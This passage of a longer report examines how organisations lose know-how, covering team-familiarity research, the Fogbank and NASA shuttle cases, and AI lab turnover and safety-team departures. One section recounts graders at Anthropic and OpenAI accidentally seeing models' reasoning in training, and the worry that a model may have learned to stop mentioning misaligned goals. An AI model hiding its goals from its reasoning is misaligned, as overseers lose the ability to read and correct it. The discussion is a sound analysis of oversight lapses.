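Tenure can mean time in an organisation or time with the same colleagues. *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance* (Liang, Moreland and Argote, 1995) reports an early experiment on the second kind. People learned to assemble transistor radios, either in groups or alone. A week later, everyone had to recall the procedure and build a radio in a group of three. Those who had trained in a group kept the same partners, while those who had trained alone joined a newly formed group. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios.

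Both sets of people had learned the same task, so the researchers looked for an explanation in videotapes of the groups working. They concluded that training together had helped mainly by building transactive memory. According to a review by Lewis and Herndon (2011), later laboratory and field studies consistently found that groups with better transactive memory perform better.

Commercial software teams are closer to an AI lab than people assembling radios are. Huckman, Staats and Upton (2009), in *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance*, studied teams at Wipro, a software services company based in Bangalore, using detailed company data instead of questionnaires. They measured a team's familiarity as the average number of times each member had worked with each of the others. Greater familiarity and more years in a particular role, such as project manager, were both associated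 with better performance. Years at the firm had no consistent relationship with performance.

In *The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact*, Huckman and Staats (2013) measured familiarity by how much team members had worked together over the previous three years. Across 1,004 projects involving 11,376 employees, a 50% increase in familiarity was associated with 19% fewer defects and 30% smaller deviations from budget.

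When people leave, a team loses familiarity faster than experience, because familiarity belongs to pairs of people. A team of n people has n(n−1)/2 pairs, and each person belongs to n−1 of them. If every pair has worked together equally often, replacing one person with a stranger removes 2/n of the team's familiarity but only 1/n of its combined tenure. In a team of ten, that is 20% of the familiarity and 10% of the tenure. If three of the ten leave, 21 of the 45 pairs remain, so the team keeps 70% of its tenure but only 47% of its familiarity.

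Growth has an even larger effect. In an earlier example, a safety team of ten hired ten more people and its average tenure halved. Only 45 of the enlarged team's 190 pairs have worked together before, so average familiarity falls by about 76%. A reorganisation that breaks up teams and puts everyone with unfamiliar colleagues can do similar damage without changing tenure or attrition.

These calculations treat all shared experience as equal, which it probably isn't. *Unpacking Team Familiarity*, which studied three years of projects at a large Indian software firm, found that familiarity helped significantly more when people had gained it in the same location. A lab whose safety staff work in several cities may therefore get less from each shared project. A team's average familiarity can also hide how that familiarity is spread among its members. In a sample of 1,942 software teams, *Understanding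 Shared Familiarity and Team Performance through Network Analytics* found that the pattern of links between members helped predict performance even after allowing for the average. For example, if everyone in a team has worked with one veteran but not with each other, the team loses all its familiarity when the veteran leaves.

The Wipro results don't prove that keeping a team together makes it better. Managers may keep teams together because they already work well. Software defects are also easier to count than gaps in safety knowledge.

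Huckman and Staats cite research in which 73% of commercial aviation incidents happened on a crew's first day of flying together. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of flying takes place on first days. If the share is 30%, the incident rate on first days is about six times the rate on later days. If it is 60%, the ratio is only about 1.8. They also cite a NASA study that avoids this problem by comparing two kinds of crew directly. Tired crews who knew each other made about half as many errors as rested crews who didn't.

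### The case against long tenure

People who have worked together for a long time may stop looking elsewhere for ideas. *Competing Effects of Individual and Team Experience on Knowledge Sourcing Behavior* (Valentine, Staats and Edmondson, 2012) cites earlier research in which experienced teams sought less knowledge from outside and kept to set ways of thinking. Levin and Cross's weak-tie finding gives this worry some support, since it suggests that close colleagues have less new information to share with each other.

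Too much familiarity can also hurt performance. Huckman and Staats describe a study of professional basketball teams in which familiarity reduced bad passes, but teams with too much of it made more errors. They suggest that opponents had learned to predict the players' moves. This would matter to an AI lab whose safety team was trying to catch a model that had learned from records of the team's past tests. Most other safety work has no opponent, so the basketball result has little bearing on it.

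Research and other creative work may benefit more from newcomers. Huckman and Staats note that much of the evidence for familiarity comes from fairly routine, if skilled, tasks such as surgery, auditing and flying. They suggest that in creative work, fresh perspectives might outweigh the benefits of knowing one's colleagues. *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory* (Argote, Aven and Kush, 2018) cites a 1966 study by Wells and Pelz in which turnover improved the performance of groups of scientists. Turnover could have this effect if newcomers correct mistaken official beliefs, as they do in March's simulation.

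The evidence against long tenure is weaker than the evidence for working together. Huckman and Staats say that researchers don't know much about how the benefits of familiarity change over time, so nobody can tell a lab how many years together is too many. Much of the argument against long tenure is also an argument for bringing in new people, which a growing lab can do without losing anyone. Familiarity may even help a team use different perspectives. In a second study at Wipro, teams whose members had diverse experience generally did worse, but teams whose members were very familiar with one another used that diversity to improve.

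### Replacing one member

When one person leaves a team, the others may go on dividing up the work as if nothing had changed. *Group cognition, membership change, and performance* (Lewis, Belliveau and colleagues, 2007) compared groups with different amounts of turnover. Groups in which one person had been replaced did worse than groups that kept everyone and, surprisingly, worse than groups in which everyone was new. According to a summary by Argote and colleagues, the remaining members tended to ignore what the newcomer could contribute and expected the newcomer to fill the departed member's role. An entirely new group has no earlier division of work to rely on, so its members have to find out what each person can do.

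In their own experiment, Argote and colleagues tested whether the damage depends on who talks to whom. They asked 109 groups of four to program a tool that sorted news items by date, removed duplicates and let the user search by keyword. The researchers gave each member information about a different component, without telling them that the others had different information. In some groups, all four members could message each other. In the rest, three of them could communicate only with a central member.

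Each group practised for 30 minutes. The researchers then replaced a randomly chosen member in some groups without warning. After that, the groups had 30 minutes to build the tool and a few more to suggest new features.

Turnover had opposite effects in the two arrangements. Where everyone could talk to everyone, groups with a replacement made 0.72 more errors and suggested 1.28 fewer features than stable groups. Where messages went through a central member, groups with a replacement made about 1.6 fewer errors and suggested about 1.4 more features. The averages across all groups were 2.0 errors and 4.4 features.

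The evidence that turnover harmed the fully connected groups is less certain than the evidence that it affected the two arrangements differently. The standard errors on the 0.72 and 1.28 were 0.86 and 0.79, so either result could be due to chance, but the difference between the arrangements was statistically significant for both errors and features. Scores on a transactive memory questionnaire followed the same pattern, falling with turnover from 55.1 to 52.4 in the fully connected groups and rising from 50.9 to 52.9 in the centralised ones.

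Messages to the newcomer help explain the difference. Members of centralised groups sent the newcomer a much larger share of their messages, and groups that did this had stronger transactive memory. In a fully connected group, the three people who already knew each other could keep talking among themselves. Many research teams work in this informal way, and a newcomer to one could hear from hardly anyone despite being free to message everybody.

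The experiment is less informative about what a team forgets when someone leaves, because the replacement received the same special information as the person who left. The group lost a working relationship and half an hour's practice, but no essential facts. In a lab, a departing safety engineer may be the only person who remembers how a safeguard once failed. The participants were also 22 years old on average and had known each other for less than an hour, whereas lab colleagues may have spent years learning whom to ask.

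Other team studies leave the same gap. In the radio experiment, nobody left between training and testing. The Wipro study measured the quality of current projects but did not trace whether a particular lesson was retained after the person who learned it left. David and Brachet's ambulance study came closer, but it concerned trauma calls, which are common enough that the remaining staff can keep learning from them.

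## Case histories: lost knowledge and repeated errors

Case histories can follow one piece of know-how for decades, from the people who first had it to those who later needed it. Investigators have described organisations in nuclear weapons production, human spaceflight and AI training that lost or neglected what their staff knew. Staff departures played a clear part only in the weapons case.

### Nuclear weapons and Fogbank

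MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that nuclear weapons could in a sense be "uninvented". If design work stopped and no new generation learned from the existing designers, the physics would still be in textbooks, but anyone who wanted a weapon would have to rediscover much of the craft. They based the argument on interviews with American weapons designers and the history of how the bomb spread.

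The designers of the 1980s worked with computer programs of up to a million lines that left out important parts of the physics. They thought a prediction pretty good if it came within 25% of the energy that a test explosion released. They therefore needed judgement about which results to trust. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, younger designers acquired this judgement by taking their results to senior colleagues who had seen many tests. A recruit with a physics background took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Estimates of the number of good designers in the country ranged from about fifty to seventy. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and found that he couldn't.

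Some of these designers had reason to exaggerate, because they opposed a ban on nuclear tests and the argument that only practising experts could look after the weapons helped their case. The designers also worked on highly optimised designs, in which small errors matter more than in a cruder bomb. MacKenzie acknowledges both problems and uses the historical record as a check.

The Soviet programme is the most informative example. Klaus Fuchs worked as a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description and diagram of an American bomb. The Soviet team therefore had good explicit knowledge but no personal contact, since nobody from the American project joined it. The team took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to build the original. Yuli Khariton, who led the work, said his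 staff had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. However, the Soviet Union also had to create an atomic industry in those years, and the team may have repeated some work because it could not be sure the stolen documents were right.

Other evidence is mixed. Livermore, a second American weapons laboratory, opened in 1952 with full access to the documents at Los Alamos, but had no successful test until 1955, partly because it had deliberately tried different designs. But the first tests by other countries all seem to have worked, which MacKenzie accepts as evidence against the strongest version of the argument. Documents probably helped newcomers see what was possible and avoid some dead ends, but the newcomers still had to do most of the learning themselves.

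In a later American case, an organisation tried to repeat its own work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the case in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009). Fogbank is a classified material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. American plants made it in the 1980s. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. The agency had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone with production expertise had retired or left. The old facilities were gone, except for a pilot plant that could make small test quantities.

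The NNSA knew all this from the start. It listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks and made a sensible plan to deal with it:

1. It would open a new production plant in March 2005, which would leave two years to relearn the process before the first warhead was due.
2. While builders worked on the new plant, staff would practise in the pilot plant.
3. The agency would look into a substitute material that was easier to make.

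The plant opened about a year late. It was the first new manufacturing facility on its site in 30 years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. The NNSA and the contractor also disagreed about which safety rules applied. The W76 programme manager had no authority over the construction schedule. He took the problem to headquarters, but nobody resolved it. The delay left half the planned time for relearning.

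Work at the pilot plant stopped in 2003 because the NNSA had moved the money to other weapons. When it resumed in 2004, staff discovered that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the product, but they did less of this work than planned. The NNSA had dropped the idea of a substitute in 2000 because the Navy preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests, computer models could not yet show that a substitute would behave identically, and the agency was confident that it could make Fogbank again. In its own review of an earlier refurbishment programme, for the W87 warhead, the agency warned that assuming it could make a material because it had done so before is often a mistake.

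In March 2007, the final batches of Fogbank turned out to have problems. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, made up of $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million for work on a substitute and $24 million to keep an idle assembly plant ready.

People have used this case to argue for different conclusions. A newspaper report treated it as evidence that technical expertise was eroding as Cold War staff retired. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objected that GAO had found terrible management, not a lack of expertise. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argues that the loss of Fogbank had been used to justify building new warheads, and that the agency only needed to give production some emphasis. Both groups campaign on nuclear policy, so they have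 a stake in the answer.

The two explanations fit together. The NNSA needed time to relearn the process because the knowledge had gone, and poor management used up that time. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency later announced that it had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008, only about a year after the bad batches. The loss was expensive but not permanent, and the NNSA at least knew what it had forgotten. A frontier lab that loses track of why a safeguard exists could probably also work it out again, if its managers knew that something was missing and left time to look for it.

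Better records might not have been enough. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, citing a 2009 article from Los Alamos, says the technical explanation was an impurity. If the original material depended on an impurity that nobody knew mattered, workers in the 1980s could not have recorded its importance. MacKenzie's interviewees say more generally that documentation was never exact enough to guarantee an identical product, and that workers learned to fill the gaps. In one metal bonding process, a change from shiny to slightly hazy showed that a surface was clean, and workers could spot it by eye better than any instrument could.

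Software has an advantage here because engineers can copy a training script exactly, including any quirk that happens to matter. But when they tidy the script or rewrite it for a new system, they may remove a step that looks accidental, just as the impurity could have been lost.

### Challenger, Columbia and the lessons database

NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 even though the people with the crucial knowledge were still there. The shuttle broke up shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven, because rubber seals called O-rings had become too stiff in the cold to hold back hot gas. *Reflections on safety*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site by a former spacecraft test engineer, recounts that engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had recommended a postponement the night before because of the freezing temperatures, and that NASA managers pushed back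 until Thiokol's management approved the launch.

Hot gas had eroded O-rings on shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster. *Reflections on safety* describes how NASA explained the erosion away with a faulty model that appeared to show a margin of safety, and never carefully analysed the seals' flight history. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, stress that people in several of the teams and contractors involved knew of the risk, but the organisation did not bring their knowledge together. They cite the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who calls the underlying process the "normalization of deviance", in which an organisation gradually comes to accept a departure from what the design allows when nothing terrible happens.

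NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The 24 flights before the Challenger disaster gave little evidence of who was right, because even if the engineers were, there was a 79% chance (0.99^24) that all 24 would return safely. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 67.5.

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the boosters, and later crews flew with the new seals whether or not anyone remembered the old ones. The broader lesson, that a problem isn't safe just because earlier flights survived it, did not last as well. In 2003, Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had broken off on many earlier flights and that managers had come to accept it, much as their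 predecessors had accepted O-ring erosion.

The lessons of Challenger were available to everyone at NASA, since the accident was famous and a presidential commission had published its findings. But a principle about warning signs helps only if someone recognises that foam hitting the shuttle is one of those signs. An AI lab could face the same problem if it fixed one faulty grader and recorded the lesson as being about that grader.

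NASA set up a paper-based collection of lessons in 1992 and an online database, the Lessons Learned Information System, in 1994. When GAO surveyed managers a few years later, only 23% had ever entered anything, according to Government Executive's *NASA managers not sharing lessons learned, report says* (2002). Managers complained that the database was hard to search and seldom useful, and some were reluctant to discuss their mistakes.

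Ten years later, little had changed. For the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012), auditors surveyed the managers of 28 science and spaceflight projects launched since 2005:

| What project managers reported | Managers out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Had used the database | 16 |
| Had contributed a lesson | 12 |
| Knew of the requirement to contribute | 10 |
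| Found the database useful | 6 |

One manager found nothing useful but was glad to be able to say that the team had "checked this box". Contributions were also sparse, with only 84 lessons added across NASA from 2006 to 2009. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) supplied 47 of these, and the ten other sites averaged less than one each per year.

NASA's rules had weakened over the same period. Its policies of 2002 and 2005 told managers to submit lessons throughout a project, for example at major milestones. From 2007, managers had to submit them only when the project closed. By then, a project might have had several managers, and the last was unlikely to know what the first had learned. One manager said that capturing lessons was in effect unfunded work on projects already short of time and money, and that teams broke up soon after launch. In 2009, the agency's chief engineer urged teams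 to record lessons while memories were fresh, but later conceded that this had made no measurable difference.

More money would not obviously have helped. Between 2008 and 2010, headquarters gave the Glenn Research Center about $470,000 for this work and received 5 lessons. JPL got $70,000 and contributed 35. The comparison is rough because JPL added its own funds and some of Glenn's money paid for agency-wide activities. JPL's internal lessons process, which covered all its projects, probably mattered more than the grant.

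Although NASA's lessons database was neglected, some staff still passed on lessons in other ways. One manager said the team had applied its lessons directly to the next satellite in the same series. Others preferred to give talks at NASA's internal forums, where colleagues could ask questions. GAO's *NASA* (2002) also notes that several centres and major programmes kept their own lessons systems. These channels work well for people in the same series of projects or in the same room. The database was supposed to reach everyone else, but it mostly failed to. At six of the ten centres, staff did not link lessons to their engineering or management standards, so an engineer could follow every standard and never come across the relevant lesson.

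NASA spent $782,000 on the database in 2011, and the inspector general doubted that the spending was worthwhile. The chief engineer disagreed, but accepted a recommendation to write a proper plan for managing knowledge. A NASA team had drafted such a plan in 2002 in response to GAO's criticisms, but the agency never finalised it.

Like NASA, the U.S. Air Force left a known problem alone. Lee (2024), in *Tolerated Organizational Forgetting in the U.S. Air Force*, interviewed 26 civilian employees in eight high-level Air Force organisations to find out why the organisations kept losing knowledge despite policies against it. Lee concludes that people saw much of the forgetting happening and put up with it, so it was neither deliberate nor quite accidental. They tolerated it because other tasks took priority, nobody was accountable for the loss, and they had become used to it. Interviews cannot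 measure how much knowledge the Air Force lost this way, but the description fits NASA's managers well, since they knew what the database was for and generally had something more urgent to do.

### Graders that could read the reasoning

The fault in the invented case of the deleted check has also happened at Anthropic and OpenAI, where automatic graders had access to written reasoning that should have been hidden from them.

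Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, has pieced together the sequence at Anthropic from the company's publications. The first known case involved Claude Opus 4. It seems to have happened because Anthropic had not settled whether to keep the reasoning away from graders, so strictly speaking it was not a forgotten lesson.

In the next case, a technical error in the training of Opus 4.6 exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic reported the error in the model's system card. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood recounts that Anthropic disclosed in this update that a separate technical error had exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. This second error had also affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

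When Anthropic reported the smaller error in Opus 4.6, the larger one had already affected the same model, and nobody had noticed. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after the first discovery, at least for this kind of exposure.

The larger error would have been easy to find. Redwood suggests that someone could have read the exact input to the grader in 100 randomly chosen samples. If 8% of samples are faulty, the chance that none of the 100 is faulty is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. For the smaller error, the same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would have required reading about 30,000 samples. Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error in the 4.6 models would have taken a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching such errors before training would have taken a couple of weeks of work.

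These estimates depend on communication as well as effort. An inspector who had not been told that graders must not see the reasoning could have read all 100 samples and found nothing wrong. Redwood raises this possibility, since miscommunication had apparently contributed to the Opus 4 case.

Redwood guesses that nobody looked because nobody was responsible, though it labels this wild speculation. It pictures many groups at Anthropic building training tasks in parallel, where any group could make the mistake. This is plausible, and it resembles the Fogbank programme, whose manager was responsible for the warhead but did not control the plant it depended on. But Redwood is an outsider, and Anthropic's staff may know of a different reason.

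No source attributes the errors at Anthropic or OpenAI to people leaving, and there is no public evidence that departures contributed. They could have, for example if someone who had dealt with the Opus 4 problem left before the next model. The case is better evidence that a lab can repeat an error while the people who know about it still work there.

OpenAI's disclosure followed in May 2026. In its post on Anthropic, Redwood had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of this pressure, and had heard that OpenAI staff were putting a lot of effort into it. OpenAI then built a system to detect the error automatically and ran it on past training runs. The scan showed that graders had seen the reasoning in some of the training of several released models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.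 For one of these models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts.

The scan did not require anyone to remember a particular training run or suspect a particular team. This helps a great deal when knowledge of how each run was set up is spread across many people, some of whom may have left. But the staff who built the scan had to know that the error was possible and worth looking for. Anthropic's disclosures may have helped with that, though OpenAI's reason for building the system is not public.

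The damage is uncertain. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reported no clear reduction in how informative the models' reasoning was, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI kept its policy of avoiding such grading and said it was working on better internal processes. Redwood, which reviewed a draft, mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. Redwood still thought it possible, though unlikely, that a model had learned to stop mentioning misaligned goals.

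Redwood did not treat the errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work, and noted that the company did not rely heavily on models' written reasoning in its safety arguments at the time. The main harm was therefore some loss of confidence in that reasoning as evidence. The same lapse would be more serious in a lab whose safety case depended on reading a dangerous model's reasoning.

### Why failures dominate the record

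All of these cases came to light because something went wrong. GAO focused on Fogbank because it was one of the most significant technical problems in the refurbishment programmes. The NNSA presumably remade many other components without much trouble, and auditors had no reason to write about them at length.

This kind of selection can make a harmless condition look like a cause. Suppose 500 out of 1,000 engineering projects lose key staff, and 2% of projects fail whether or not they lose key staff. Investigators will find that key people had left in about 10 of the roughly 20 failures. Each of those 10 could make a convincing case history about lost knowledge, even though departures made no difference to the failure rate. To discover this, someone would also have to study the 490 or so projects that lost key staff and succeeded.

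This objection applies less to the Fogbank case than to most, because GAO documented step by step how the lack of know-how led to the delay. The case is good evidence that such losses can cause costly delays, but it cannot show how often they do.

Well-documented successes are harder to interpret. After the submarine USS Thresher sank in 1963, the US Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme to ensure hull integrity. Its principles include continual training, critical self-evaluation and learning from past lessons. According to *Reflections on safety*, the Navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since. The USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968, had not been certified, partly because of schedule pressure. This record is impressive, but SUBSAFE also involves strict checks and a management structure that gives safety independent weight, so it is unclear how much of the success came from remembering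 lessons. NASA was studying the programme shortly before it lost the space shuttle Columbia.

What the public learns about errors at AI labs depends on which labs search for them and publish what they find. Before its scan, OpenAI appeared to have kept graders away from written reasoning. A lab that has reported no such errors may have prevented them, but it may also have never checked its old training runs, or have checked them and not published the results.

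## Staff records: how much AI labs lose and what moves with people

Staff records show how many people leave AI labs, where they go and how long the remaining staff have been there. Outsiders compile most of these records from online career profiles, which contain job titles and dates but little about what a person knew.

### How many people leave

The most widely quoted retention rates come from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), which follows careers through public LinkedIn profiles. Among people who had joined each company at least two years earlier, the share still there after two years was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. The Meta figure covers the whole company, because LinkedIn doesn't list Meta's AI division separately.

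If people leave at a steady rate, two-year retention implies that about 18% of staff leave OpenAI each year, 11% leave Anthropic, 12% leave DeepMind and 20% leave Meta (1 − √R, where R is the share who remain after two years). These rates are fairly ordinary for the industry. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) found that just over 52% of engineers at major technology companies stayed for four years, or a loss of about 15% a year.

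Anthropic's 80% retention rate probably describes only about a hundred people. It covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, and Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that Anthropic began 2023 with only 85 employees. For a group that size, the 95% margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so Anthropic's two-point lead over DeepMind could easily be chance, though its 13-point lead over OpenAI is less likely to be.

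The figure is also weak evidence about retention among people who have joined since. Some news reports obscure this. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, describes the 80% as the retention rate for employees hired over the last two years, but most of those employees had not yet had time to complete two years.

Newer figures for individual labs are scarce. The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer was still quoting the same rates in 2026, and the latest edition of the talent report, SignalFire (2026), has no retention rates by lab. It reports attrition of about 9% among engineers at twelve large technology companies, but this includes long-serving engineers, who are usually less likely to leave than recent hires. The published rates for AI labs therefore predate most of the labs' current staff. They also predate Anthropic's stock market listing in November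 2026, which may affect how long people stay.

LinkedIn profiles may also have wrong or missing dates, SignalFire warns. They rarely show whether someone resigned or was laid off, which matters for Meta because it made large job cuts in 2022 and 2023.

### Arrivals, departures and growth

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports more recent figures from a company called Zeki Data. In August 2026, Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. It left out managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff, and it may have missed some people without public profiles.

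Zeki measured how many people join a lab for each one who leaves. In 2025, the ratio was 22 at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026, though Zeki compiled the data before that quarter ended. Since 2022, research and engineering headcount has grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind.

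A high ratio of arrivals to departures can mean that few people leave or that the lab is hiring very fast. If a lab's headcount grows by a fraction g in a year and a fraction a of its staff leave, it must hire g + a, which is 1 + g/a arrivals for every departure. Putting Zeki's growth rates and 2025 ratios into this formula gives annual leaving rates of about 7% at Anthropic and 21% at OpenAI. These are reasonably close to the 11% and 18% from SignalFire's retention rates, even though Zeki and SignalFire counted different people in different years.

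Another SignalFire figure fits much less well. In August 2025, SignalFire said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were growing their engineering teams two to three times faster than they were losing people. For Meta, this roughly agrees with Zeki. But if Anthropic had only three arrivals per departure while growing by 152% a year, about three-quarters of its engineers would have to leave each year. That is hard to believe, since the company kept 80% of an earlier group for two years. Zeki's ratio of 22 is more plausible but may be too high, because people tend to announce a new job promptly but may not update their profiles for months if they leave without one.

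Ratios can also mislead about particular skills. Zeki found that 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind in the past year specialised in language models or systems that combine text with images and other data, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. Nolan reports this as a net loss, but if two people joined for each one who left, DeepMind gained about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost. It may still have lost know-how if those who left had been there much longer.

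A headcount gives every departure the same weight. Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left in August 2026 after 27 years at Google. If Zeki's figures included executives, he would count the same as someone hired six months earlier. Dean left with three well-known colleagues to start a company. People who leave together keep their understanding of who in the group knows what, which a person who leaves alone loses.

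### Why good retention can go with short tenure

A lab can keep nearly everyone and still have few experienced staff, because new people arrive so quickly. Suppose a lab has 100 employees, 11 of them leave during the year and the total grows by 152%. At the end of the year, 89 of the original employees are among 252, so only about 35% of staff have been there for more than a year. In general, this share is

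(1 − leaving rate) / (1 + growth rate)

The table applies the formula to three labs, but only as an illustration, because it combines two unlike datasets. The leaving rates come from SignalFire's figures for all employees hired several years ago, while the growth rates are Zeki's averages for technical staff since 2022. The calculation also assumes that both rates stay constant and that everyone is equally likely to leave.

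| Lab | Leave each year | Annual growth | Over one year's tenure | Over two years' tenure | Median tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11% | 152% | 35% | 13% | 8 months |
| OpenAI | 18% | 97% | 42% | 17% | 9 months |
| DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 70% | 48% | 23 months |

So the lab with the best retention may have the smallest share of experienced staff. Even if nobody ever left Anthropic, the share of its staff with more than a year's tenure would rise only from 35% to 40%. If Anthropic kept its present retention but grew as slowly as DeepMind, the share would be 70%.

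Anthropic's own figures support the result. The news report *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars*, based on the company's October 2026 prospectus, gives a headcount of about 5,300, five times the number at the end of 2024. Headcount therefore grew about 150% a year, almost the same as Zeki's estimate for technical staff. Even if nobody had left, at most one employee in five could have worked there continuously since before 2025. With 11% leaving each year, the share is closer to one in six, or fewer than 900 people.

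The investor Paul Kedrosky has estimated Anthropic's median tenure at roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*. That is close to the eight months in the table, but his estimate also reflects the company's rapid hiring, so it is a weak independent check.

Short tenure of this kind dilutes experience rather than removing it. On these assumptions, the number of people at Anthropic with more than a year's experience also more than doubles each year, but each of them has nearly two newer colleagues who may need to ask why a safeguard exists. DeepMind has fewer than one newer employee for every two people with that much experience.

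New staff may already be experienced. The Pragmatic Engineer found that Anthropic and OpenAI recruit mostly from large technology companies such as Google and Meta. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study from inside the company, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic has also been giving a smaller share of its technical jobs to junior staff. An experienced engineer from Google may need little help with the code but will not have seen how a particular Anthropic safeguard failed.

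Wilmers and colleagues also found that by August 2026, AI agents working interactively with staff put in six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Experienced employees who supervise this much work may have less time to explain old failures to new colleagues, though the study did not measure that.

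None of these growth rates is specific to safety teams. Tenure on a safety team could be much longer than in its lab as a whole if the team has hardly grown, or much shorter if it has just tripled in size.

### Departures from safety teams

Neither SignalFire nor Zeki reports safety staff separately. Zeki also excludes managers, so it would probably miss the people who lead safety teams. The best-known estimate of safety staff losses comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024. That August, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported his estimate that about 30 OpenAI staff worked on the long-term safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before the departures and about 16 after them.

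That is a loss of nearly half within months. At OpenAI's general leaving rate of 18%, about five of the 30 would have left in a year. Goldman names ten of the people who left, including the company's co-founders Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, so the estimate does not depend entirely on Kokotajlo's memory. But Kokotajlo was a critic of the company and decided who counted as AGI safety staff. The estimate also excludes people who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing models. Goldman reported on this team because so many people had left, so we cannot tell from it whether a typical safety team loses people this fast.

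OpenAI has also broken up safety teams. After Sutskever and Jan Leike left in May 2024, it dissolved the Superalignment team they had led, which was meant to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. It disbanded its Mission Alignment team in early 2026 and has reorganised its Safety Systems team, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*.

Breaking up a team doesn't necessarily remove anyone's knowledge from the company. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of the remaining researchers had moved to teams where they could do similar work. But it separates people who know whom to ask. If the 16 people who stayed had all worked with one another, they would have made up 120 pairs. If they were then spread evenly over four new teams, only 24 of those pairs would still work together, but the retention rate would be unchanged.

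Safety staff who work beside a model's developers can find problems before the important decisions have been made, and the developers may pick up some of what they know. Tom's Guide weighs this against the loss of independence, since a separate team is better placed to object to a release. Spreading safety staff across development teams is probably better for teaching developers routine safety practice than for maintaining specialist skills, because a lone specialist has nobody nearby who could take over.

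OpenAI's safety leadership changed again in 2026. Johannes Heidecke, who led Safety Systems, announced in July that he was leaving. Josh Achiam, the former leader of Mission Alignment, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, reportedly left too. Bakalar had been there less than a year and was reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist. Tom's Guide notes that there is no evidence they all left for the same reason.

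Leaders often know why a lab chose one safeguard over another, and some departures may leave little time to pass that on. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, reported on 9 July that a top safety and policy executive, presumably Heidecke, would leave on 24 July. Colleagues may have known earlier, but anyone who learned of it from the news had about two weeks to ask questions.

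Labs other than OpenAI have also lost safety-minded staff. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) covered Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic. But news reports are a poor basis for comparing labs, because journalists write about leaders and people who resign in protest, and seldom about engineers who quietly take another job.

Zeki made a more systematic count by checking what had happened to the 29 people named as authors on DeepMind's 2021 paper about AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Thirteen had left. That is about what DeepMind's ordinary turnover would produce, although Nolan describes the losses as heavy. If 12% of staff leave each year, 13 or 14 of the 29 would be gone after five years.

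DeepMind had also moved most of the original authors to other projects during the previous year, according to the Financial Times, which Nolan cites. Some of those projects, such as enzyme design, were close to their old work, while others concerned the company's Gemini models. AlphaFold2 is not a safety project, but outsiders could count a safety paper's authors in the same way, and would need to record reassignments as well as departures.

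### Learning by hiring

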